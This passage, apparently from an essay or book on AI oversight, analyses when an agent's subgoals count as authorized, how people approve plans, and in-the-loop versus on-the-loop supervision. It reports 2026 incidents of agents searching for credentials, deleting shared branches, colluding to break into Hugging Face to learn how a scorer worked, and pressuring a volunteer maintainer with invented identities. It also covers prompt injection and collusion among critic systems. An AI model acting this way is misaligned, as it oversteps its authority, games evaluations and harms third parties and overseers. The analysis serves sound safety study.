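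The test has to be based on what the principal would have said beforehand, because people tend to forgive a liberty that turned out well. The principal has to recognize the subgoal but doesn't need to have foreseen it, as when an engineer says "I'd never have thought of photographing it from underneath, but of course." The description of the subgoal also has to include whatever the principal would care about, such as whose property is involved and whether anyone can undo the action. For example, a plan to get power with somebody else's code would fail the test if described in full, but would pass if described only as "get power."

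The test's main weakness is that the machine usually has to guess the principal's answer. If training rewarded the machine for finishing tasks, it may be biased towards guessing yes. It seems sensible to let the machine guess when a wrong guess is easy to reverse, and to make it ask the principal otherwise.

### Three ordinary requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes incidents from the company's internal log that involved Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software.

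In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code and can exist on a programmer's own machine or on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic objects that the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

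Another agent hit an access error partway through a task. It began searching configuration files and system settings for other credentials instead of asking for permission. In a third case, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computing cluster. The agent looked up the jobs there, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

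The credential search is the clearest overreach. The agent adopted a subgoal of finding another key, and the user might well have objected, because somebody may have issued that key for different work. In the "cancel my job" case, the agent added no new goal. The user wanted a job cancelled, and the agent guessed which one. Deleting the shared branches was an overreach if the agent understood that the user might mean only local ones, but a mistake if it misread the request. In its account of a similar incident, Anthropic mentions both a misinterpreted instruction and an overeager model.

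Anthropic chose a stricter rule than the recognition test for the classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions. Whatever the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Under this rule, "Can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction, and one earlier approval of a similar action isn't enough. Taken literally, the rule would stop the drone from recharging. It is workable for Claude Code because the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without the classifier's review, so the rule applies mainly to actions that could do real damage.

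Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and only two involve a goal the agent set for itself.

| Cause | Source of the goal | Did the system set a goal nobody ordered? |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | The user set the main goal and the agent added a subgoal | Yes, a subgoal |
| Honest mistake | The user | No, the agent was wrong about the facts |
| Injected instructions | An attacker | No, but the person who ordered it had no authority |
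| A misaligned model | The model | Yes, a goal independent of the order |

Any of the four causes could lead an agent to delete the same branch, and Anthropic's defence in every case is to block the action. Preventing further attempts is harder because the remedy depends on the cause. Better information would help an agent that mistook a shared branch for its own, but it would do little for an agent that knew the branch was shared and deleted it anyway. When Anthropic published the list, it said it did not see models pursuing goals of their own in practice.

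### Why do the same subgoals keep turning up?

The credential search depended little on the particular task, because an agent fixing a bug, compiling a sales report or booking a flight would have had the same reason to look for a working password.

Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), generalized this kind of observation. They argued that systems with very different final goals will tend to adopt some of the same subgoals, including acquiring resources and staying in operation. Bostrom calls this conclusion *instrumental convergence*. The argument needs roughly four premises.

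1. The system chooses actions according to how much they help its final goal.
2. For a wide range of final goals, resources and continued operation make success more likely.
3. The system is capable enough to work this out.
4. Nothing in its goals or circumstances outweighs the benefit.

Language models may not choose actions by how much they contribute to a final goal. They learn from human text and from training to follow instructions, and the idle agents in *Read and Ignore* didn't appear to be maximizing anything. This objection is weaker for an agent that already has a task, because finishing a long task requires working out which steps lead to the end.

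The claim that staying on serves a wide range of goals has some mathematical support. Suppose a system can switch off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which leaves three others possible. If the four outcomes are ranked at random, the best one requires staying on in three cases out of four. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves more general results of this kind. But people don't give orders at random. Most orders are small and have a natural end. A drone that must return with its pictures by four gains nothing from still running at five. The claim is therefore more plausible for open-ended goals than for errands.

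The incidents of 2026 make it hard to deny that some systems understand their situation well enough to recognize what would help them, at least when it is an obvious resource such as access or information. Before then, it was reasonable to doubt that any system could. The incidents are weaker evidence that systems make long-term plans to stay in operation, which is much harder than recognizing that a password would help.

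The objection I find most useful concerns the benefit itself, because a thing can be useful without being worth its cost. Suppose the drone has a 0.90 chance of finishing on its own battery and a 0.97 chance if it uses the other county's code. If a finished inspection is worth 1 and nothing else counts, it should use the code. If its software also assigns a cost *c* to using someone else's code, it should do so only when

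0.97 − *c* > 0.90

which means only when *c* is below 0.07. A modest scruple is enough. Omohundro allows for this, since he describes his drives as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

Now suppose that the inspection is impossible by permitted means but has a 0.50 chance of success if the drone breaks the rule. The drone will break it unless *c* is at least 0.50. A value of *c* that was high enough on an ordinary day is now far too low, although neither the drone nor its order has changed. Impossible tasks are therefore especially useful for finding overreach, and test designers accidentally created several in 2026.

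### What happened in 2026

*AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) reported in July that every model tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tried to cheat in at least some cybersecurity evaluations. AISI defines cheating as pursuing a task's goal through a step that is expressly forbidden or outside the task's scope, which is close to the definition of overreach. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

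Earlier that month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

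A chain of subgoals led the agents to the attack. OpenAI wanted them to solve security problems and used a score to measure whether they had. Many of the agents had received problems that were impossible to solve as specified, and many were confident of this. They reasoned that they could still get the score if they found out how to fool the scorer, and breaking into Hugging Face was a subgoal of finding that out. The agents departed from the order at the start of the chain, when they replaced the goal of solving the problems with the goal of passing, and every later step served the new goal. They also recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks.

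The agents' stated motives only partly fit instrumental convergence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes the same investigation, lists obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials among the agents' reasons for joining, which fits instrumental convergence. But some agents deliberately risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the others. Many of them may have had little to lose because they believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, which would explain why they didn't protect their runs but not why they helped. METR attributes the help partly to a general inclination to assist "peers", which looks more like one of Luck and d'Inverno's motivations than a subgoal of anyone's task. The finding is tentative because METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as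 often unreliable.

Anthropic's incidents look more like plain overreach. In September, Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security exercises. The prompts incorrectly stated that the models had no internet access and never specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic found that the models had pursued their tasks narrowly and recklessly, but found no evidence of goals beyond those tasks. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account, which it needed for a later step. Nobody had mentioned money in the exercise, but getting it became a goal because the model needed it to buy the phone number.

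A clearer order would probably have helped with Claude Opus 4.7, which had treated a real company as a legitimate target because the company was reachable and had the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

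In an incident at AISI in late July, Mythos 5 also took 17 unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies these actions in 10 of the 122 security exercise runs it covers. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI concludes that the agent acted this way to complete its assigned task and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

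The agents had little excuse for their behaviour, even though AISI had not specifically told them to leave real people alone and, in some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. According to OpenAI's account of the evaluation, the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were not. AISI also saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly. The behaviour clearly fails the recognition test too, because no one at AISI would have agreed beforehand that manipulating a volunteer was part of the exercise.

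Follow-up work from October suggests that the gap in the order matters even less. *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that AISI edited the model's summary of its progress to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation, but the attack rate did not fall. Mythos 5 would agree that an attack would be harmful and then carry it out. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. If incomplete orders or the usefulness of resources were the whole explanation, models in the same position should have behaved much more alike. Much of the difference presumably comes from training, which is encouraging because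 developers can change it. In Anthropic's replication of a security exercise whose only solution was out of scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

Newer models aren't reliably better, though. On 28 September, AISI published results showing that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, attacked the software supply chain without authorization in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

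OpenAI's system card for Astra, by contrast, describes the model as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol, in a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra was flagged more often for credential searching, however. Both OpenAI's and AISI's results can be correct, because ordinary coding tasks seldom reward an agent for leaving its scope and AISI's simulations probably gave agents more reason to do so. OpenAI's results are more relevant to a company that wants an agent for routine work, and AISI's are more relevant to one that plans to give it hard security problems.

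### Whose orders count?

An agent that reads web pages, files and messages will also come across text that looks like an order but doesn't come from anyone entitled to give one. For example, a web page it reads while comparing hotel prices might contain a hidden instruction to email the user's contacts to a stranger. This is a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker plants in material the agent will read. An agent that obeys it adopts a goal rather than generating one, much as it does when it follows the user's order, but the attacker is not its principal.

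An agent should follow an instruction found in outside text only if it can trace the instruction to a principal who meant to authorize it. If a user tells the agent to follow the installation steps on a particular page, the user has authorized those steps, but not a request on the same page for the user's passwords. One defence against unauthorized instructions is to fix the plan before the agent reads any outside text.

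Tracing a goal to its source gets harder when agents give each other work. Anthropic notes that when one agent delegates a task to another, the second receives the instruction as though it came from a user, so even a task that the first agent invented looks fully authorized. Anthropic therefore checks the task when it is delegated. The Hugging Face agents had no such check. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments to agents it had no authority over, and METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had taken on work that originated with it.

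Real principals can also give conflicting orders. Suppose an engineer orders the drone to take close-ups of the east pier while the county's safety officer orders it to stay away from the school beside that pier. The drone should follow each person's order on the matters that person has authority over, rather than obey whichever order came last. The engineer decides which pictures the inspection needs and the safety officer decides where drones may fly, so the drone should photograph the east pier from a permitted position or, if it can't, skip the pier and report why. If two engineers with equal authority want different piers photographed first, the drone has no basis for choosing and should ask.

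A system may also have good reason to refuse an order from its rightful principal. Researchers who study how machines reason about goals use the term *rebel agents* for systems that can object to or reject an assigned goal or plan. The most convincing reason to refuse is a difference in information. If the engineer orders a low pass under the bridge and the drone's camera shows a cable that isn't on her map, she would probably want the drone to refuse. Other possible reasons are a moral conflict with the order or the system's judgment that it is poorly suited to the task. The researchers suggest that a rebel agent could explain itself and recommend another goal. They expect that refusal could damage or increase trust, depending partly on whether the objection shows expertise.

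Refusing a goal is different from replacing it. A drone that stays on its pad and reports the cable has dropped an ordered goal without adding one, and the engineer can still overrule it or send a better map. If it flies off to inspect another bridge it judges more urgent, it has also set a goal of its own. Refusing alone is much easier to defend, although it can still do harm, for example when the order was to deliver medicine. It also depends on sound reasoning, and a model that can reason its way to the false belief that a real person is simulated could reason its way to a bad objection too.

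Even so, the 2026 incidents suggest that designers should make it easier for a system to refuse a task. In one of Anthropic's four cases, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Many of the Hugging Face agents had correctly concluded that their task was impossible, but reporting this would not have earned a passing score. An agent in that position needs a way to report that it can't do the job within the limits, and scoring that doesn't count an accurate report as a failure.

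## What does a person approve when approving a plan?

Suppose the bridge drone had planned from the start to unlock the charging pad with the neighbouring county's access code, and had sent its plan to an engineer before take-off. She would have struck out that step if she had seen it. But if the plan said only "recharge at the roadside pad", she would have had no reason to object. Approval protects a principal only against what the approver can see, and that depends on what the system shows her.

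### Four things to approve

A system can ask someone to approve its goal, its whole plan or a single action. A person can also give a *standing authorization*, which is permission in advance for every action within stated limits.

These take very different amounts of time. Suppose the roads department flies 30 inspections a year, each with 200 steps. The engineer needs one minute to confirm a goal, ten minutes to read a plan and 15 seconds to check a step. Writing a good set of limits takes her two hours, but she does it only once.

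| What she approves | What she sees | What can slip past | Time for 30 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | The result the drone is aiming for | A bad method | 30 minutes |
| The plan | The route, the order of the piers, the charging stop | An error inside a step, or an event the plan leaves out | 5 hours |
| Each action | One step at a time | A harmful combination of harmless steps | 25 hours |
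| A standing authorization | The limits, but no particular flight | Anything harmful that the limits allow | 2 hours |

Confirming the goal helps most when the order is ambiguous. The agent that was told "cancel my job" could have asked its user which job to cancel. A system should also ask separately about a goal it has set itself, such as inspecting the smoke. But an engineer who confirms only the goal learns nothing about the method, which included the access code.

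A plan shows a person the agent's method while it is still easy to change. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent reasonably plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger. The request was clear, so confirming the goal wouldn't have caught the problem.

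Someone who approves single actions can see facts that didn't exist when the agent made its plan, such as the final price or the exact recipient of an email. But she sees the actions one at a time, so she can miss what they do together. For example, an agent might copy customer records into a working folder, compress the folder and upload "backup.zip" to a file-sharing site. A person asked only about the upload would see what looks like a routine backup and not know that it contains customer records.

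With a standing authorization, the engineer has to imagine the flights in advance. If she lists the actions the drone may take, the software blocks any action she didn't think of, including some useful ones. If she lists forbidden actions instead, the software allows any action she didn't think of.

### How much detail should the approver see?

An engineer who approves "photograph pier 6" can't catch an error in step 143, where the drone's camera focuses on the handrail instead of the concrete. If the drone shows her all 200 steps, she could catch the error, but she may well miss it.

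Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They used Magentic-UI, an open-source Microsoft research prototype whose agents browse the web, run code and handle files under a person's supervision. Twelve employees of a large technology firm each gave it three tasks. They could edit the plan before the agent started and read a description of every action.

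The person and agent together got one of nine attempts wrong when putting a pizza in an online shopping cart, five of ten when finding every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and ten of twelve when working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The recipe errors usually occurred because the agent never scrolled through the site's appetizer section. These counts exclude runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time.

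The one failed pizza order shows that a detailed log can leave an error undetected. The participant had added two side dishes, and the log reported three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two. Looking in the cart would have been the kind of check that Zhu and Cai (2026) call for in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*. They argue that checking an agent's work means comparing the actual state of the world with the objective, since a model's belief that it succeeded isn't enough.

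Shorter summaries have the opposite problem. In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed twelve people finished tasks, summarized in three different ways, and asked whether the agent's answer was correct. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the process had seemed reasonable. This is worrying for plan approval because a plan describes a process, and a sensible process can still produce a wrong answer.

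People found the most errors with a summary organized around the task's specification. The researchers therefore built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on another twelve people. These participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. These are rough estimates because the sample was so small, but listing assumptions still seems worthwhile. An engineer can judge "I assume the east bank is open to drones" in a few seconds, but would easily miss the same assumption in a list of 200 steps.

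### Why can't anyone approve everything a plan might lead to?

Suppose the drone's plan has ten yes-or-no contingencies, such as whether the wind exceeds a certain speed and whether the charging pad is free. If they are independent, the flight can take

2¹⁰ = 1,024

different courses. At one minute each, the engineer would need about 17 hours to read them all, and an eleventh contingency would double that.

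If the drone flies straight home when any of the ten problems occurs, the number of possible courses falls to just 11, one for each problem and one in which nothing goes wrong. Such a plan is much easier to approve than one in which the drone tries to work around problems, though it will also fail more often.

Even a plan without explicit contingencies often doesn't run exactly as written. If each of the 200 steps independently has a 99.5% chance of going as planned, the chance that all of them do is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%.

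So the engineer can really only approve a summary ("photograph the piers in order, charging halfway"), a set of limits ("stay over the river, below 30 metres, and return by four"), or both, rather than a course of events. The limits have the advantage of applying to all 1,024 courses, as long as something enforces them.

### When should a change of plan need fresh approval?

If nearly two flights in three depart from the plan somewhere, the engineer can't approve every departure without going back to approving individual actions. Photographing pier 5 before pier 4 because of glare shouldn't need her approval, but a shortcut over the school playground should, even if it saves time.

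A reasonable rule is that the drone should ask again whenever a change affects something the person relied on when she approved the plan. She presumably cared about the goal, the cost, the people and property involved, and whether anyone could undo the result. She also relied on certain facts. If she accepted a low pass because the map showed no cables and the camera now shows one, the drone should ask again even though it hasn't deviated from the plan.

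Small changes can add up. If gusts lead the drone to move its route five metres towards the school ten times, each move looks minor, but the route ends up 50 metres from where the engineer approved it. The software should therefore compare each new route with the plan she approved rather than with the most recent revision.

Waiting for an answer can be dangerous too. A drone with a nearly flat battery can't hover over a river until the engineer replies. A good plan therefore includes something safe to do in the meantime, such as landing on the nearest clear bank, and the engineer approves that in advance with the rest of the plan.

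### Planning together in Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI combines several kinds of approval. When a user enters a task, a lead agent called the Orchestrator asks a question if the request is unclear, then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes by chat. Nothing runs until the user presses or types "Accept".

Mozannar and colleagues chose ordinary language for plans because people can understand and edit it easily. A plan written as a computer program could express more complicated behaviour, including every contingency, but fewer users could check it.

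The user stays involved after accepting the plan. Mozannar and colleagues describe an employee who wants to book a shuttle to work. She corrects the booking link in the plan and specifies the pick-up point. While the agent is working, she takes over its browser to choose a different seat. The agent then prompts her to enter her payment details and approve the booking. This last check is an *action guard*, which stops the agent before a step that would be costly or hard to reverse. Afterwards she can review what the agent did and save the plan to reuse.

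The employee approved the saved plan for one morning's shuttle, and by next month the price or the pick-up point may have changed. If she reruns the plan without checking it, her old approval becomes something like a standing authorization whose limits she never wrote down.

The agent can also interrupt the user halfway through a task. To keep interruptions to a minimum, the designers instructed the Orchestrator to turn to the user only for clarification, or for help after other agents had failed. They had no data on the right moment to interrupt, so they settled on the wording by trying out the system informally. The rule saves time, but an agent that has found a quick and unauthorized way forward may not consult the user, because it isn't stuck and may see nothing to clarify.

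### How do developers plan with agents?

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in the summer of 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. All had experience with agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the sample may not reflect how other companies work.

Many of these developers work hard on the plan. One writes a specification, has an agent research the problem, and questions the agent until it has gathered enough context. A second agent then condenses the result into the prompt that starts the coding. Another developer challenges the agent's design choices, asking why it needs two classes (units of code) instead of one. A third writes the crucial code personally when the agent keeps misunderstanding what is needed. The developers also break large tasks into small pieces that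 they can test separately, which leaves the agent fewer decisions to make on its own.

It is hard to know how much a plan should specify. One developer described a plan to travel from X to Y with a break at T. An agent will write code that stops at T, but the developer would want an adjustable setting for how long the stop lasts. Both programs fit the plan, so someone could read it carefully, approve it and still get the wrong program.

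Some developers also set limits before giving the agent any work. One keeps a list of things the agent must never delete. Another uses the default settings, and so relies on a standing authorization that someone else wrote.

Once the agent started, the developers rarely watched it. Several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. One said they look at the plan and don't care what the agent does in between. This saves a lot of reading, but it makes sense only if agents keep to their plans, and the interviews give some reason to doubt that they do. One developer had seen an agent make an important technical decision and forget it hours later. Another said that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent began doing things nobody had asked for.

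Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't compare plans with the resulting code, so their study doesn't show how often agents depart from a plan. The small tasks probably made departures less likely, since an agent has less opportunity to depart from a plan in five minutes than in five hours. For longer work, it would be safer to check the finished result against the plan, as one developer effectively does by reading and approving every line.

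### Fixing the plan before reading anything

Software can also force an agent to keep to its plan. In a design often called *plan-then-execute*, the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads any text that an attacker might have written. This is mainly a defense against prompt injection.

Suppose the roads department asks an agent to summarize the day's messages from contractors and email the summary to the engineer. The planner receives only this request and produces three steps: open the inbox, summarize today's messages, and send the summary to the engineer's address. The agent reads the messages only after these steps are set. One message contains a hidden instruction to forward the bridge's security plans to a stranger. The instruction might fool the agent, but the surrounding software runs only the listed steps, and forwarding the plans is not one of them.

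This makes the engineer's approval more meaningful, because the list can't grow after she accepts it. But she still doesn't know what the steps will contain. Even if the agent sends its report to the right person, the hidden text could lead it to report falsely that a cracked pier is sound.

The design also makes the agent less flexible. If a contractor writes that the full report is behind a link, the agent can't open the link unless the planner allowed for that. The agent could stop and request a new plan, but a planner that reads the contractor's message is exposed to anything hidden in it. A person should review the new plan even if she approved the old one.

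### Asking before and during a task

Some alignment researchers have proposed similar arrangements for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or exceed people in most kinds of work. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort. Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie.

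A task-directed AGI can question its user before and during a task. Arbital adds the condition that the system must recognize when a situation is ambiguous, because an agent that is certain which job its user wants to cancel will not ask.

The discussion below the entry describes a fuller version, in which the AGI explains its plan and the probable consequences, people check them, and the AGI acts. The people then observe the results before making another request. The AGI would also try to avoid unnecessary side effects and report any large effects it still expected. I think describing these effects is a valuable addition to a list of steps, because an engineer who can't follow the chemistry of a new concrete sealant can still object to "this will kill most of the fish downstream". But she depends on the system to predict the effects correctly and report them honestly.

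One commenter objects that requiring a person for every medium-term or long-term decision would quickly become impractical. People would need AI systems to help them decide, and those systems would also need decisions from people. If every decision led to three more, there would be 3⁵ = 243 decisions five levels down, and 364 in total, including the first. The commenter suggests consulting the person only occasionally and having the system predict the answer the rest of the time. That would save a lot of effort, but a predicted yes isn't plan approval, because nobody outside the system has confirmed the plan.

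Arbital also points out that a task-directed AGI may tempt its users for as long as they have it. Approval can stop a plan that the user would dislike, but not a terrible one that the user ordered and is happy to approve.

### Separate planners, critics and agents

In most of these arrangements, the same system writes the plan and carries it out. Eric Drexler's open agency model would separate those roles. He intends it for large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and accepts that a single agent may be fine for driving a car.

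People first give a goal to several generative models, which produce competing plans. Other AI systems criticize and compare the plans. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later restatement, people then use this criticism to choose a plan. Specialized agents carry it out in small increments, each with a budget and a schedule, while separate systems monitor the work and report back so that people can revise the plan. The same powerful model could fill any of these roles, because Drexler divides the work without limiting the ability of the systems that do it.

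The person approving a plan benefits mainly from seeing alternatives and criticism. An engineer who sees one plan for a new bridge can only ask whether it seems reasonable, but if she sees four plans and a list of faults in each, she can ask why only one puts a pier in the deepest part of the river.

Choosing a plan conveys little information about what people want. As one commenter on Drexler's post, *The Open Agency Model*, points out, picking one plan out of four billion conveys only 32 bits, or 4 bytes, while the plan itself would probably take up kilobytes. Nearly all of the plan therefore comes from the model that wrote it. The commenter doubts that choosing adds much, but that undervalues rejection, since a single bit is enough to turn down a disastrous plan. The arithmetic is a better argument for letting people edit plans and give repeated feedback, as they can in Magentic-UI.

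Another comment on the post argues that a written plan isn't enough to rule out deception, and that researchers should also examine the model's internal activity while it writes the plan. Drexler considers it more important to understand a proposal than the process that produced it. He argues that a plan has to specify concrete actions and that evaluators can favour plans whose explanations survive scrutiny. This works if a dangerous plan looks dangerous under close examination, but less well if each instruction is clear and the danger comes from their combination, as in a bridge design that will fail in its tenth winter.

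### Does the planner contain the whole alignment problem?

In July 2022 the alignment researcher Nate Soares raised a more basic objection to Drexler's earlier proposal to divide AI into separate services. He argued that the separate systems would either be too weak to matter or include one so capable that it brought back the whole alignment problem. In an open agency, that system would most likely be the planner, because inventing a new drug takes more ability than following instructions for making it. If the planner had goals of its own, it could write plans that served them, and people would be choosing among the plans it wrote.

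Soares addressed this to an imaginary Drexler and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one. Drexler replied that he doesn't assume intelligence has to be limited. He argues that even superintelligent systems would find it hard to collude under conditions that are natural to set up. The planner can be extremely capable and untrustworthy, as long as other capable systems have no reason to cover for it.

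*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists conditions that make collusion harder: many systems with different histories and opposing objectives, limited communication channels, and schemes that a single defector can expose. If ten critics each have an independent 30% chance of exposing a hidden flaw, the flaw gets past all of them with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But if the critics are copies of one model with the same blind spots, they may all catch the flaw or all miss it, and the probability that it gets past them stays at 70%.

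In the attack on Hugging Face, supposedly isolated agents managed to coordinate. This shows that having many agents isn't enough to prevent collusion, and that designers can be wrong about which agents can communicate with each other. It doesn't refute Drexler, because he says collusion is easier when agents can communicate freely and when only some of them need to collude, and the attack didn't need every agent to take part.

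In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad takes a position between the two. He finds Drexler's argument convincing for large, carefully designed groups of systems, but expects that two systems set against each other would become almost certain to collude as they approached superintelligence. He also accepts that the planning component might contain what Soares calls "enough AGI". He proposes that software prove mathematically that a policy meets a formal specification, and that the people affected then review reports on its likely results and decide whether to deploy it.

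Such a proof could cover every course a plan might take, which no human reader could do. But it would be only as good as the specification and world model behind it, and writing those for anything as complicated as a city would be extraordinarily difficult. In March 2024 davidad marked the draft as largely outdated by his later work, though he still described the later work as an open agency architecture.

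Drexler's reply refutes the claim that separate systems must be weak. It answers the worry about the planner less well. Critics that never collude can still miss a flaw, even if they are as capable as the planner, because a well-hidden flaw can be harder to find than to hide. Carrying out the plan in small, monitored steps helps if the flaw shows up early, but not if the bridge fails in its tenth winter, after the department has accepted every step and opened the road.

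## How do human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop supervision differ?

Suppose the bridge drone sends its route to the engineer and she doesn't answer. Under human-in-the-loop supervision, the drone stays on the ground until she approves the route, while under human-on-the-loop supervision, it takes off unless she rejects it. This difference can exist even when her screen, her training and the route are the same.

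Anyone who supervises several machines is silent towards most of them at any given moment, so the rule for what a machine does when its supervisor doesn't respond can determine the outcome in more cases than the supervisor's own decisions do.

A person "on the loop" can also have more or less power. The engineer might be able to veto the route before take-off, or only to call the drone back once it is flying. Calling it back works well enough for a drone, which can turn round, but stopping an agent doesn't undo an email it has already sent.

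### Ten levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels of automation, partly to counter the idea that a system is either automated or not. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) use the scale to study people who supervise drones in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. The last column below follows from the scale's descriptions but isn't part of the scale.

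| Level | What the computer does | If the person stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The computer acts |
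| 7 | Acts, then tells the person | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only on request | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to tell the person | The computer acts |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The computer acts |

Human-in-the-loop supervision is level 5, which human factors researchers call *management by consent*, and human-on-the-loop supervision is level 6, or *management by exception*. Level 4 also requires a person, but to carry out the action the computer recommends, not to approve it. Level 7 could count as on the loop if the person can interrupt an action after hearing about it, though the scale doesn't include interruption.

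Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, gives a later, nine-level version that leaves levels 5 and 6 unchanged. He argues that staying "in the loop" isn't a binary choice, and that debates about it are really about which level to use. That is true of a whole system, which can work at different levels for different jobs. The bridge drone might recharge at level 7, reorder the piers at level 6 and fly near the school only at level 5. For any single plan, though, the system either acts or doesn't act when the supervisor says nothing. This default changes between levels 5 and 6, but the numbering makes the change look no bigger than the step from 2 to 3.

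The scale's inventors never meant it to guide designers on which level to choose, but critics complained that it didn't. Simple arithmetic helps with the choice between levels 5 and 6.

### What does silence cost?

Suppose the engineer examines half of all plans. Of those, she recognizes 80% of the bad ones as bad and approves all the good ones.

If a supervisor examines half of all plans and misjudges 20% of the bad ones she examines, a bad plan has a 10% chance of running (0.5 × 0.2) under human-in-the-loop supervision, where every plan needs her approval. Under human-on-the-loop supervision, a plan runs unless she stops it, so a bad plan has a 60% chance of running (1 − 0.5 × 0.8). However, human-in-the-loop supervision leaves half of the good plans waiting for an answer, while human-on-the-loop supervision delays none of them.

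Here is what happens to 1,000 plans if 1% of them are bad:

| | In the loop | On the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans that run, out of 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Good plans that wait, out of 990 | 495 | 0 |

More generally, let *a* be the share of plans she examines and *d* the share of bad plans she recognizes when she examines them. The gap between the two arrangements is

(1 − *ad*) − *a*(1 − *d*) = 1 − *a*

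which is the share of plans nobody looks at. Her skill drops out. If training raised *d* from 80% to 90%, bad plans would run 5% of the time in the loop and 55% on the loop, and the gap would still be 50 percentage points.

Requiring consent also delays the same share of good plans, so the choice depends on how much harm a bad plan does compared with a delay. In the example, consent stops five more bad plans and delays 495 good ones, so it is worth requiring if one bad plan does more than 99 times as much harm as one delay. That is probably true of deleting a shared branch of code, since the delay takes a few minutes and the deletion could set work back by weeks. Photographing pier 5 before pier 4 does far too little harm to justify requiring consent.

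This assumes that the engineer leaves unread plans unapproved. With 495 good plans waiting and colleagues asking where their pictures are, she may start approving plans without reading them. If she does so for the whole unread half, bad plans run 10% + 50% = 60% of the time, the same as on the loop, even though the department would still describe her as in the loop.

Requiring consent also works only when it is safe to wait. Mitchell and colleagues describe a 1999 Predator drone accident in Bosnia, in which ice formed on the aircraft and the extra work left the operators too slow to respond. They argue that automatic flight control would have prevented the accident. So a drone that needs the engineer's consent in mid-air also needs a safe fallback she has already approved.

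### When the veto window is too short

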